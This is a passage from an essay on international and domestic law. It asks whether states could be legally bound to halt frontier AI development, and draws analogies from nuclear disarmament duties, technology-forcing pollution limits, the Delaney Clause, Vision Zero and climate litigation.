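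This is a dynamic duty written into law. The goal stays fixed, but what the state must do now depends on what it can do, so inability reduces its current obligations without cancelling later ones. "Available resources" also include help from other countries, so a poor state can't use a lack of resources as an excuse if it has turned down assistance.

States could write an AI treaty in the same form. The distant goal might be a verified halt on systems above a certain level. The immediate steps might be funding inspection technology and setting up a register of large clusters. The minimum core might be the ability to order a dangerous training run to stop and confirm that it has stopped. A government that could do none of this after five years would struggle to explain why.

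Experience with the covenant suggests caution, because nobody has found a simple way to measure the maximum of a state's resources, and some judges doubt that they can define a minimum core. In the *Grootboom* case of 2000, about homeless families near Cape Town, South Africa's Constitutional Court declined to define one because it lacked the information. It asked instead whether the government's housing programme was reasonable, and found that it wasn't, because it offered nothing to people in desperate need. An AI treaty might be easier to apply in one respect, since counting registered clusters is simpler than measuring access to adequate food. But progressive duties suit problems that don't get worse while states make slow progress, and AI development may not allow that much time.

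### Nuclear disarmament

The duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament is the closest legal parallel to a global halt. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most parties promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, while the five that already had them (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep them for the time being. But Article VI committed every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament. Nobody in 1968 thought disarmament was close, and it still is not.

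On its face, Article VI imposes an obligation of conduct. In 1931, in a dispute over a railway between Lithuania and Poland, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice held that a duty to negotiate does not include a duty to reach agreement. But in 1996, when the UN General Assembly asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons, the court interpreted Article VI more strictly. It described a duty to negotiate in good faith and thereby "to achieve a precise result", which was disarmament in all its aspects. The judges agreed unanimously that states must pursue such negotiations and bring them to a conclusion.

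Some lawyers think the court went too far. Christopher Ford, an American official who worked on nuclear policy, argued in 2007 that Article VI requires states only to pursue negotiations, and that the General Assembly had not asked the court about it. The court's opinion was also advisory, so it did not bind any state as a judgment binds the parties to a case. These are fair objections. The duty is also hard to apply because no state can conclude a negotiation alone. If one nuclear power offers reasonable terms for 20 years and another rejects them all, it would be odd to say that both have broken the same duty. The most sensible reading may be that a state breaks Article VI when its own conduct prevents a conclusion, but the court did not say this.

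The United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. In 2014 the islands' government brought claims at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed states over the duty to negotiate disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance, so only those three cases went ahead. India and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the Marshall Islands argued that customary law imposed the same duty on them.

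In October 2016 the court dismissed all three cases without deciding whether anyone had broken a duty. It held that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed its claims, because the three governments could not have known that it opposed their conduct on this point. The vote in the British case was eight to eight, and the president's casting vote decided it. The judgments therefore left the duty as it stood in 1996. They show that a state can have a legal duty for decades without any court ruling on whether it has complied.

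### What the duty has changed, and the failure of 2026

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now. Article VI probably explains little of that fall, since the end of the Cold War gave both superpowers strong reasons of their own to disarm. But China is now building up its arsenal, and New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range warheads, expired in February 2026.

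The duty's effect on argument is easier to see. At the treaty's conferences, held about every five years, states without nuclear weapons can demand an account from those that have them. At the 2000 conference, the nuclear powers gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. In 2017 many other states, dissatisfied with progress, adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined the ban, and under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention a treaty creates no obligations for a state that hasn't consented to it.

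The latest NPT review conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), an important reason was a sentence in the draft stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Diplomats said the American delegation insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, withdrew the text when he saw there was no consensus, and called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Russia's foreign ministry did not consider the lack of a document a tragedy, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО* (2026).

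The deadlock is weaker evidence against Article VI than it may seem. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each broke down over a single regional issue, and thinks such issues should not be their focus. A conference can fail over Iran without any state rejecting the duty to disarm. Still, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds that states also remain divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful use of nuclear technology.

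This history offers some encouragement to anyone who wants a legal duty to negotiate an AI halt. Article VI has survived several periods when disarmament looked hopeless, and no nuclear power has openly renounced the goal. But more than half a century after the treaty came into force, negotiators have not produced the disarmament it calls for. That delay has left the nuclear powers roughly where they were, with weapons they have not used since then. If AI talks were equally slow and developers kept building stronger systems, they could build a dangerous one before negotiators reached an agreement. A duty to negotiate would therefore need a deadline or an interim limit on development.

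### No treaty requires a halt

All these duties come from a treaty or established law, but no treaty now requires anyone to halt frontier AI. The Council of Europe adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024, but it does not specifically address the risk of human extinction. The American and Chinese statements of 2026 about dialogue and incident reports don't oblige either country to stop building anything.

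Customary law doesn't oblige states outside a treaty to halt AI development. Article 38 of the Vienna Convention allows a treaty rule to bind them as custom, but no state with leading AI developers has halted those developers' work, whether from a sense of legal duty or for any other reason.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* shows what consent might look like. Under the first article of this draft, each party would not develop superintelligence or seek to, would prohibit *and prevent* all such development within its borders, and would assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against development elsewhere. Any government can keep the promise not to build superintelligence itself, but preventing all development within its borders is much harder. A government that did everything reasonable and still missed a secret project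 would probably be in breach under this wording. Even before ratifying the agreement, a state that had signed it would have a smaller duty under the Vienna Convention not to defeat its purpose.

Drafters could choose a gentler wording. The clauses below are invented, and the last column assumes that a global halt never comes about.

| Type of duty | Possible clause | Has a party broken it? |
|---|---|---|
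| Result | No one in a party's territory shall exceed the training limit | Yes, if anyone there exceeds it, unless force majeure applies |
| Conduct | Each party shall use all reasonable means to prevent such training | Only if it neglected reasonable means |
| Negotiation | The parties shall negotiate a global halt in good faith and conclude it | Disputed, as with Article VI |
| Progressive | Each party shall take steps towards a verified halt, to the maximum of its resources | Only if it stood still, moved backwards or neglected the minimum |

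Only the first clause outright forbids exceeding the limit. The other three would bind a state even when a global halt was unachievable, but a state could comply with any of them for years as AI systems became more dangerous.

### Whether existing duties already reach frontier AI

Some lawyers argue that states don't need a new treaty to have duties about catastrophic AI risk. The fullest argument, in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), combines two bodies of law.

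In the Rio Declaration of 1992, states agreed to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. Druzin and colleagues argue that this has grown into a general principle of international law that extends to public health and dangerous technology. In 2011, for example, the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that due diligence requires states that sponsor deep-sea mining companies to act on plausible signs of risk even when the evidence is insufficient.

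The second is the human right to life, which obliges states to protect people as well as not to kill them. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, expects states to exercise due diligence against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, even if nobody has yet died. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to natural disasters, so the threat need not come from a human being. The victims also need not live in the state where the danger begins. Druzin and colleagues conclude from this that states must assess the risk of extinction from AI and regulate AI development by both governments and companies. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) likewise holds that a state may in some cases be responsible for failing to protect people from being killed by non-state actors, possibly including AI systems.

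The argument is serious, but strong authority weighs against parts of it. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that no international court had authoritatively recognized precaution as a principle of general law. Some scholars confine the principle to the environment. In cases about protecting individuals from attack, the European court has also used a stricter test, which requires that the authorities knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate" risk to life.

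The human rights cases also concern more familiar dangers than superintelligence. One, against Turkey, was about a rubbish tip beside a slum, where an explosion killed 39 people after an expert report had warned of methane. In another, about rising seas, the committee found that Australia had not violated the right to life. Druzin and colleagues cite that case because the committee looked 10 to 15 years ahead. A court would have to go well beyond these decisions to cover a danger whose existence experts dispute, though it might be willing to if the experts came closer to agreement.

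Jurisdiction is a more practical problem. The European and Inter-American courts can't give binding judgments against the United States or China. China has signed but never ratified the treaty that the Human Rights Committee monitors. The United States has ratified it, but denies that it applies outside American territory. Customary law also protects the right to life, so the argument doesn't fail for these two countries, but it can't rely on many of the rulings that give it detail.

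The duty to prevent cross-border harm avoids some of these difficulties, because it is customary law and doesn't depend on a human rights treaty. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British ships about mines in its waters, whether or not Albania had laid them. In 2001 the International Law Commission adopted articles on hazardous activities that cover a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of significant harm. Where such a risk exists, a state should require prior authorization, assess the danger and consult the countries at risk. Many people think frontier AI poses such a risk. However, the articles cover only harm through physical consequences, and lawyers could dispute whether that includes damage done through other people's machines by software that has escaped human control.

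Even a court that accepted all of this would probably not order a halt. These are duties of due diligence, and states have considerable freedom to choose how to fulfil them. Regulators usually do so with licences, supervision and safety rules. Druzin and colleagues deliberately leave open what form AI regulation should take. They come closest to supporting a halt when they write that, if developers can't design AI systems to respect the right to life, states would have to consider whether continuing such programmes is compatible with that right at all. Anyone who wanted a court to order a halt would need to show that no lesser measure could control the danger, which is the point on which supporters of a halt and supporters of pacing disagree.

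The case for a legal duty to halt is even weaker for companies, because human rights law does not bind them directly. Under the UN's guiding principles on business, companies should respect human rights, but the principles create no legal obligation. A government that wanted to fulfil its own duty would have to impose it on companies through domestic law.

The duty to cooperate is the part of this law that most plausibly requires something new from governments. In 2001 Ireland sued Britain over a nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea, and the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that prudence and caution required the two countries to exchange information about the risks and work out ways to deal with them. If the same duty covers frontier AI, the United States and China can't excuse themselves by saying that a halt is impossible, because they can tell each other about dangerous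 systems without one.

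## Past standards set beyond what was achievable

Legislatures have set safety standards that nobody could meet at the time, sometimes on purpose, despite objections like Lon Fuller's. The history of those standards is a more practical test of whether such a law can bind anyone than Fuller's imaginary king.

### A 90% cut in car exhaust

In the 1960s, federal law let American regulators demand only as much control of car exhaust as existing technology allowed, and the technology improved slowly. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay its development. At the end of 1970, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require that cars of the 1975 model year emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) than the 1970 limits allowed, and stay that clean for 50,000 miles. It also required a steep cut in nitrogen oxides a year later.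 *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Chen, Abeles et al., 2004) says the government deliberately set these limits beyond what existing devices could do to make companies develop new ones, an approach lawyers call technology forcing.

The act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend the 1975 limits for one year, but a company had to show both that the technology was not available and that it had made every good-faith effort to comply. The suspension also had to be essential to the public interest, and the EPA could not grant it if an independent study by the National Academy of Sciences had found that the technology existed.

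Five manufacturers asked for the extra year in 1972. By then the EPA had data from 500 test vehicles. Only one had met both limits, and it had not been driven 50,000 miles. The agency refused all five requests because it predicted the companies could be ready by 1975.

In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit agreed that the EPA could count on technology that engineers would probably finish in time, but found the agency's forecast unreliable. The EPA had estimated emissions at 50,000 miles by multiplying emissions at 4,000 miles by a "deterioration factor". The National Academy of Sciences used a factor of 2.5. The EPA's average factor for hydrocarbons from Ford's cars was 0.8, which implied that the cars would get cleaner with age. For a car that emitted 0.3 grams per mile at 4,000 miles, the Academy's factor gives 0.75, which is above the limit of 0.41, while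 the EPA's gives 0.24, which is below it.

The court also compared the consequences of the two possible mistakes. An unnecessary one-year delay would harm the environment modestly. If the EPA wrongly refused a delay, the companies might have no legal cars to sell, and about one American job in seven depended on car production. The judges were sure that the government would relax the limits at the last minute rather than close the industry. A late reprieve would hurt the company that had tried hardest to comply. Ford appeared to be ahead, and because the new controls made cars perform worse, it would be left selling worse cars than rivals that had done less. If nobody believed the deadline for an AI halt, developers that prepared for it would likewise fall behind those that expected the government to back down.

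The court returned the case to the EPA without ordering a suspension. In April 1973 the agency granted the extra year but imposed interim limits. Its ruling, reprinted in the U.S. Senate's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), set the strictest limits for California, where every new car would need a catalytic converter, an exhaust device that turns pollutants into less harmful gases. Californians bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, so manufacturers could gain experience with converters there before using them nationwide.

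About 85% of 1975 cars had catalytic converters, Chen and colleagues report. But Congress postponed the final emissions limits in 1974 and again in 1977, both times at the industry's request, according to *Milestones In Auto Emissions Control*.

| Pollutant | Limit set under the 1970 law (grams per mile) | Original model year | Model year it took effect nationally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
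| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994 |

The EPA now gives 1981 as the year when new cars first met the amended standards, which included a nitrogen oxide limit that Congress had relaxed to 1.0 grams per mile. Roughly a third of petrol cars from 1981 and 1982 also had waivers that let them emit up to twice the normal limit of carbon monoxide.

Carmakers met the law's standards at least five years late, but the law probably deserves much of the credit for cleaner cars, because buyers had little reason to pay for a device that mainly benefited other people's health. It is less clear whether the impossible deadline helped, since a strict limit with a realistic date might have worked as well. The carmakers also knew roughly what to build, and by 1972 they were testing several kinds of catalyst. AI developers have no comparable device that would solve alignment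 once refined and mass-produced.

A deadline also doesn't prevent a company from making itself unable to comply. Chrysler spent only 10 to 16% as much on emissions research as General Motors or Ford, and some people suspected it of stalling. The settlement of the 1969 lawsuit made matters worse by forbidding carmakers to share such research. Vinsel writes in *Establishing the State of the Art* that this left an "information vacuum" just when the EPA needed to know what was feasible.

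### Where a company may plead infeasibility

The same act required each state to write a plan to bring its air up to national health standards within three years of the EPA's approval of the plan. Union Electric, a power company, ran three coal-fired plants around St. Louis that emitted more sulphur dioxide than Missouri's plan allowed. It had not challenged the plan in the 30 days after the EPA approved it. When the agency notified it of its violations in 1974, the company asked a court to review the approval on the grounds that compliance had become economically and technologically impossible.

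In *Union Electric v. EPA* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the company's argument, in three steps:

1. A court reviewing the approval could consider only objections that would have justified the EPA in rejecting the plan.
2. The act told the EPA that it "shall approve" any plan that met eight criteria, and feasibility was not among them.
3. So neither the EPA nor the court could reject a plan for being infeasible, whenever the company raised the objection.

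The justices quoted Senator Edmund Muskie, the bill's manager, who had warned that industries might have "to do what seems to be impossible at the present time".

Infeasibility still mattered in some settings after the ruling. A company could raise it with the state while the state was writing its plan, and could later ask for a temporary exemption, which Union Electric had already received. A governor could ask the EPA for more time. Any EPA order requiring a polluter to comply had to set a reasonable deadline. The court left open whether infeasibility could be a defence against penalties.

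This arrangement separates the standard that public health requires from what a particular company must do in a given year, which the argument from impossibility treats as a single question. A company's inability to meet the standard could change its timetable but was no reason to lower the standard. The arrangement is a firmer version of the duties of gradual progress in the treaty on economic and social rights.

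The court observed in a footnote that no plan is literally infeasible, because a polluter can always shut down. Likewise, an AI developer can always stop its training runs. But Congress could not guarantee that a deadline would be met by refusing to accept excuses. Many cities were still violating the air standards in 1977, when Congress gave them more time.

### A zero that kept getting stricter

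The 1970 limits stayed fixed in grams per mile while technology improved enough to meet them. Another American standard, the Delaney Clause, became harder to meet as science improved. In 1958 Congress required companies to show that new food additives were safe. At the urging of Representative James Delaney, it added that no additive counts as safe if it is "found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal". The clause has no exception for small risks or large benefits.

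*FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause* (Merrill, 1988) describes how the clause became a problem for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where Merrill had been chief counsel. Better chemistry revealed previously undetected traces of substances in food, and the FDA had to regulate more of them as additives. More extensive animal tests showed that more substances caused cancer, including some that people had eaten for decades. Saccharin had been on the market since the early 1900s when researchers linked it to cancer in animals in the 1970s. The FDA proposed a ban in 1977, but Congress blocked it.

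The FDA then tried to create an exception for trivial risks. In 1986 it approved two dyes for drugs and cosmetics applied to the skin, although both had caused tumours in animals. It estimated an exposed person's risk of cancer at no more than one in nine million for one dye and one in 19 billion for the other. If all of the roughly five billion people then alive had used the second dye, the expected number of cancers would have been about a quarter of one case. A federal court overturned both approvals in 1987 because the law did not allow the agency to make such an exception.

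The EPA made a similar attempt with four pesticides. It had allowed residues of them in processed food before anyone had evidence that they caused cancer. In 1988 it concluded that they did, but kept the permissions because the risk was negligible. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Les v. Reilly* (1992) recounts that a federal appeals court held that this violated the clause, which did not let an agency make an exception for negligible risks, even if the exception was sensible.

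Congress made the change itself in 1996, with a House vote of 417 to 0. The new law removed all pesticide residues from the definition of a food additive, so the clause no longer covered them. Residues now had to meet a standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm", which a committee report interpreted as no more than one additional cancer per million lifetimes. Turner (1998), in *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated*, points out that the old rule had never required zero pesticide residue, since processed food could contain as much residue as the law allowed on the raw crop. Turner, who defends the clause, also stresses that it survived for other additives. In January 2025 the FDA used the clause to withdraw approval of the dye Red No. 3, which causes cancer in male rats by a process that the agency said does not occur in humans.

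The clause was therefore binding, since it forced agencies to act against their own judgement and only Congress could release them. It is doubtful that it made food safer, at least at the margin, because it treated a risk of one in 19 billion like a serious one. A zero target for AI could go wrong in the same way. If developers had to halt until testers found no misbehaviour at all, every improvement in testing would prolong the halt, which would give developers a reason to resist better tests.

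### Vision Zero

The Swedish parliament adopted Vision Zero in October 1997. Its long-term goal is that nobody should be killed or seriously injured in road traffic, and the design of the transport system must follow from that goal. Vision Zero is an official policy goal rather than a rule that a court could enforce whenever someone dies.

Vision Zero also makes the designers of the road system, including road authorities and carmakers, ultimately responsible for its safety, whereas traffic safety work had traditionally concentrated on drivers' mistakes. Road users must still obey the rules, but if they fail to, for instance through ignorance or inability, and people are hurt, the designers must take further measures. Claes Tingvall, one of the policy's main architects, and Narelle Haworth explained in 1999 how this leads to specific speed limits. A pedestrian will usually survive being hit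 by a car at 30 kilometres an hour, so cars should go no faster where they share space with pedestrians. Where head-on crashes are possible, the limit should be 70. Authorities that want higher speeds have to separate the traffic.

Road deaths in Sweden fell from 541 in 1997 to 204 in 2020, but they were already falling, so it is difficult to say how much of the drop was due to Vision Zero. The calculation below uses official totals.

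| Period | Deaths at start and end | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–1997 | 1,307 to 541 | 3.2% |
| 1990–1997 | 772 to 541 | 5.0% |
| 1997–2020 | 541 to 204 | 4.2% |

Swedish road deaths fell faster under Vision Zero than in the period since 1970, but more slowly than in the seven years before its adoption. Those seven years included a deep recession, which tends to reduce traffic, and 2020 was the first year of the pandemic. Since 2010 the Swedish totals have also excluded suicides, which explains a small part of the decline. Great Britain had no zero target, yet its road deaths fell 49% between 1997 and 2010, from 3,599 to 1,850, compared with a 51% fall in Sweden.

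The evidence for individual measures is better. From 1998 Sweden rebuilt many rural roads with a cable barrier between opposing traffic, and evaluations found that deaths on them fell by around three-quarters or more. The parliament's target of zero may have helped engineers get money for the barriers, but they could have built them without the target.

Sweden's interim target was no more than 270 road deaths in 2007, and the actual number was 471. The parliament did not treat the goal as having lapsed. It set a new interim target of no more than 220 for 2020, which Sweden met.

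The Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik made a different objection in 1999. He argued that eliminating road deaths could cost so much that overall mortality would rise, because poorer societies have less to spend on health and other kinds of safety. This objection to pursuing the goal to the end would apply even if zero deaths were achievable, but it does not count against cheap barriers. People who fear that a long AI halt would delay cures reason much as Elvik did, and they too can accept a measure that causes little delay.

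### A target that Congress abandoned

The car limits and Vision Zero are popular examples partly because things improved, so they are a poor guide to how such targets usually turn out. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002, which went worse, required every American state to make all its pupils proficient in reading and mathematics by the 2013–14 school year. Schools that missed their yearly targets faced growing penalties.

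The law let each state decide what "proficient" meant, and a federal study found that 15 states lowered their standards between 2005 and 2007. By 2011 nearly half of all public schools were still missing their targets. The Obama administration then exempted most states, and Congress dropped the goal in 2015. Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob found in 2011 that the law had raised mathematics scores among younger pupils, but they found no gains in reading. Officials ended up with a requirement they could not sensibly enforce, much as Fuller would have predicted.

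A few chosen histories show that targets beyond current ability can have some effect. They can't show how often such targets succeed, even with one failure included, or what would have happened under easier targets. They are also a limited guide to an AI halt. Each government could regulate everyone who sold cars or food in its own country, whereas a global halt needs rivals to agree. None of these laws required an industry to stop improving its main product. And a missed deadline meant another year of smog or road deaths, but left time to try again.

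### Goals that people can approach

Karin Edvardsson and Sven Ove Hansson offered a more general way to judge ambitious targets in *When Is a Goal Rational?* (2005). People set goals, they argue, in order to guide and motivate action, so a rational goal is one that helps people achieve it or get closer to it. They propose four tests:

- **Precision:** the goal tells people what to aim for and, ideally, how far to go and by when.
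- **Evaluability:** people can find out how close they are.
- **Approachability:** people can at least get closer to the goal.
- **Motivation:** the goal moves people to act.

An approachable goal is one that people can get closer to, so it can be rational even if nobody will ever fully meet it. Vision Zero does well by this standard because each road death prevented is a step towards zero and officials can count the deaths that remain. Its weakness is imprecision, since the Swedish parliament set no date for reaching zero, though interim targets partly make up for this.

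The tests can conflict. Turner reports that in 1996 an activist group opposed to the change in the pesticide rules argued that "'No Cancer' is always a better rallying cry than 'A Little Bit of Cancer'". A risk limit of one in a million may rally fewer people, but it gives a regulator more guidance on which residues to tackle first. Advocates of a halt face a similar choice between a demand that rallies supporters and one that an inspector could apply.

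"No more capable AI until alignment is solved" combines two targets, a ban and a condition for lifting it. Governments can approach the ban by degrees, for example by lowering the permitted size of training runs or bringing in more countries, and inspectors could measure both. Whether partial success would make anyone much safer depends on whether the danger grows gradually or comes from a single system.

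Progress toward the condition is harder to measure. Researchers can make AI systems more reliable, but they have no agreed scale for alignment comparable to grams per mile. Better tests can also hide progress. Suppose a system misbehaves in 20 of every million tasks and testers catch half the cases, so they report 10. A year later the developer has halved the true number to 10, but the testers now catch every case, so they report 10 again and the improvement doesn't show. A condition that could be evaluated would have to specify the tests, the pass mark, and what happens when the tests improve.

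American food law has dealt with a version of this problem. An exception to the Delaney Clause allows a cancer-causing drug in animal feed if an approved test finds no residue in the meat, so the test effectively defines "no residue". According to a legal opinion, *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection*, the FDA need not switch to the best test available once it has approved one. Keeping the same test makes the standard easier to meet. This would be risky for AI, because developers could train their systems to pass a test known in advance.

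### Who would certify that alignment is solved

No Child Left Behind shows the risk of letting those who must meet a target define success. AI developers would be tempted to define it leniently, as the states were, and would have more money at stake. Governments would not be neutral either if they wanted their own companies to win the AI race.

Under the Clean Air Act, the carmakers supplied the data, the National Academy studied feasibility independently, the EPA decided, and a court checked the EPA's reasoning. The D.C. Circuit would not let the EPA override the Academy's conclusion by changing the assumptions behind it unless the agency explained why the new ones were reliable. Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the outcome but admitted that he did not know enough about "dynamometer extrapolations" to judge the EPA's statistics. He wanted rival experts to be able to challenge the agency's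 methods before it decided. A body that certified AI systems would need such challenges even more, because experts agree less about how to test alignment than engineers did about how to test exhaust.

Someone would also have to decide how much proof is enough. The 1973 court was lenient towards the carmakers because wrongly refusing to delay the standard could have closed factories, while wrongly delaying it meant a year of slightly dirtier air. If a misaligned system could kill everyone, wrongly ending a halt would be far worse than wrongly prolonging it, so a developer should have to meet a very high standard of proof before it resumed. Someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely, and counts the patients who would die waiting for new medicines, would choose a lower standard. The certifier's standard of proof would therefore depend on how desirable a halt is, which no test of an AI system can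 settle.

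## Duties to future people: climate targets and nuclear waste

Climate change and nuclear waste will mostly harm people who have not been born yet. These people can't vote, sue, sign a treaty or retaliate, so nobody has to bargain with them. Kant thought that each generation owed the next some improvement, but he didn't say how much. Governments have had to express this duty in numbers, and have often said that they could not meet it.

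Derek Parfit described the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose a society uses up its resources, and people two centuries later live worse lives as a result. The policy also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after enough generations nobody alive would have been born under a thriftier policy. If these people's lives are still worth living, the policy has not made any of them worse off, because without it they would not exist. It is then hard to say whom the society has wronged.

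Parfit thought the wasteful policy was still wrong because the people who do live will be worse off than those who would have lived instead. Others argue that people can complain of being left below a decent minimum even if they owe their existence to the policy that left them there. Either argument is enough to support a duty to future people, but doesn't determine how demanding that duty is.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls suggested working out what each generation owes later ones by asking what rate of saving people would choose if they did not know which generation they belonged to. Under his "just savings principle", each generation passes on enough capital, knowledge and working institutions for a just society to last. Rawls expected poor generations to save less than rich ones, so being less able to save reduces a generation's duty without removing it. Once just institutions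 are secure, he thought, a generation has no duty to keep making its successors richer.

### What states will accept

Eric Posner and David Weisbach argue in *Climate Change Justice* (2010) that a climate treaty must leave every state better off in its own judgment, because otherwise some states won't sign. They don't deny that people have duties to future generations, or that rich countries should help poor ones, but they think a treaty that also tries to fulfill those duties will fail.

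Stephen Gardiner distrusts arguments of this kind. In *A Perfect Moral Storm* (2011), he describes a problem in which each generation can gain a little by leaving large harms to the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each generation can give up 1 unit to spare its successors a loss of 3. If every generation does so, each one after the first loses 1 instead of 3. But a generation can't change what its predecessors did, and its successors can't reward or punish it, so it gains nothing from the sacrifice. Each generation therefore has a motive to call its duty infeasible, and the people who would object are not there to do so. Gardiner calls the resulting self-serving reasoning moral corruption.

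Posner and Weisbach's test is good advice for someone drafting a treaty, since an ideal treaty that nobody signs does nothing for future people. But it is much too lenient as a limit on what states owe. A state could shrink its duty by caring less about its descendants, much as Estlund's Bill could escape his by being selfish. A treaty could also benefit every government that signs it and still leave future people badly off.

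John Broome proposed a way round the deadlock in *Climate Matters* (2012). Emissions are wasteful because they cost their victims more than it would cost the emitters to stop. In principle, people alive today could therefore cut emissions without sacrifice by letting future people pay. Suppose the cuts cost 10 now and spare later generations 50 in damage. A government could borrow the 10 and leave later taxpayers a debt of 20. The living would lose nothing, and later generations would gain 30.

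Broome thinks it would be fairer for the living to pay, since they are doing the damage, but he prefers his proposal to continued inaction. Gardiner warned in 2017 that it comes close to extortion, because a generation that can charge its successors for not harming them may raise the price. This is a fair worry about justice, but Broome's proposal still weakens the common excuse that voters' refusal to make sacrifices puts deep cuts out of reach, since a government could spread the cost over a century.

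### Courts and the two excuses

In 2015 the Dutch foundation Urgenda persuaded a court in The Hague to order the state to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25% below 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) upheld the order. It derived the duty from the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

The state argued that the extra cut would have no measurable effect on global temperature and that the Netherlands could not solve the problem alone. The court answered that each country is responsible for its own share, however small. The 25% figure came from a 2007 scenario by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, that required developed countries as a group to cut emissions by 25 to 40%. The court applied this range to the Netherlands individually because the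 state had not explained why the country should do less than the others.

The court accepted that human rights law must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on a state, and that it requires suitable measures rather than success. But the Dutch state could hardly use this exception, since its own target had been 30% until 2011. The state wanted to do less by 2020 and catch up later, but the court replied that delay makes later cuts larger, more expensive and riskier. The court also refused to rely on newer scenarios that assumed technology would remove greenhouse gases from the air, because no such technology yet worked on a large enough scale.

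Simple arithmetic supports the court's point about delay. Suppose a country emits 100 units a year and can emit only 1,000 more in total. Once it starts cutting, it reduces emissions by the same amount each year until they reach zero.

| Years of delay | Cut needed each year afterwards | Years left to reach zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 units | 20 |
| 5 | 10 units | 10 |
| 8 | 25 units | 4 |
| 10 | all 100 units at once | 0 |

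A government that takes office in the tenth year of a climate target can truthfully say that it can't comply. Its position is like that of Adams, who couldn't keep his six o'clock appointment because he had gone to the cinema, except that the government's inability was caused by its predecessors' choices.

According to International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)*, the Netherlands met the target in 2020 but no longer met it afterwards, partly because emissions rose again after the Covid-19 lockdowns. The government had closed one coal plant years early and doubled its green energy subsidies for 2020 to €4 billion. The ruling clearly changed policy, but the pandemic makes it difficult to say how much of the emissions cut the ruling caused.

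In the *Neubauer* case of March 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a climate law that shifted burdens to later years. Young people had challenged the law, which required a 55% cut in emissions by 2030 but said too little about what would follow. The court relied on an estimate that Germany could emit about 6.7 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020, and the law would let it emit nearly all of that by 2030. After that, only drastic restrictions would keep the country within its limit. The court held that the law threatened the complainants' future freedom and told parliament to set targets for the years after 2030. Parliament then raised the 2030 target to 65% and moved the date for climate neutrality forward to 2045.

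The German court also held that other countries' higher emissions do not excuse the state. It reasoned that a country that needs others to cooperate should avoid giving them reasons not to. But the claimants who won were living people, and the court said that the unborn do not yet have fundamental rights. The constitution does, however, oblige the state to protect the conditions of life for future generations.

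In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women who are especially vulnerable to heatwaves. It found, by 16 votes to one, that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life. Switzerland had missed its own emissions target for 2020 and had never calculated how much it could still emit. The government argued that there was no established method for calculating a national limit. The judges were not convinced, and noted that the German court had already rejected a similar argument. They also rejected the argument that one country's emissions are too small to matter. To establish a breach, it was enough that reasonable measures could have had a real prospect of reducing the harm.

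On the same day, the court dismissed a case that six young Portuguese people had brought against more than 30 states, largely because they had not first used the Portuguese courts and most of the states had no jurisdiction over them. Although the court had rejected Switzerland's excuse, the Swiss parliament declared two months later that the country was already doing enough, and the court could not make the government act.

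Domestic courts have continued this approach. In January 2026, the District Court of The Hague found that the Netherlands had violated the European Convention in a case about the Caribbean island of Bonaire (EJIL: Talk!, *Fair Share Obligations in Climate Change Litigation*, 2026).

### When another seller steps in

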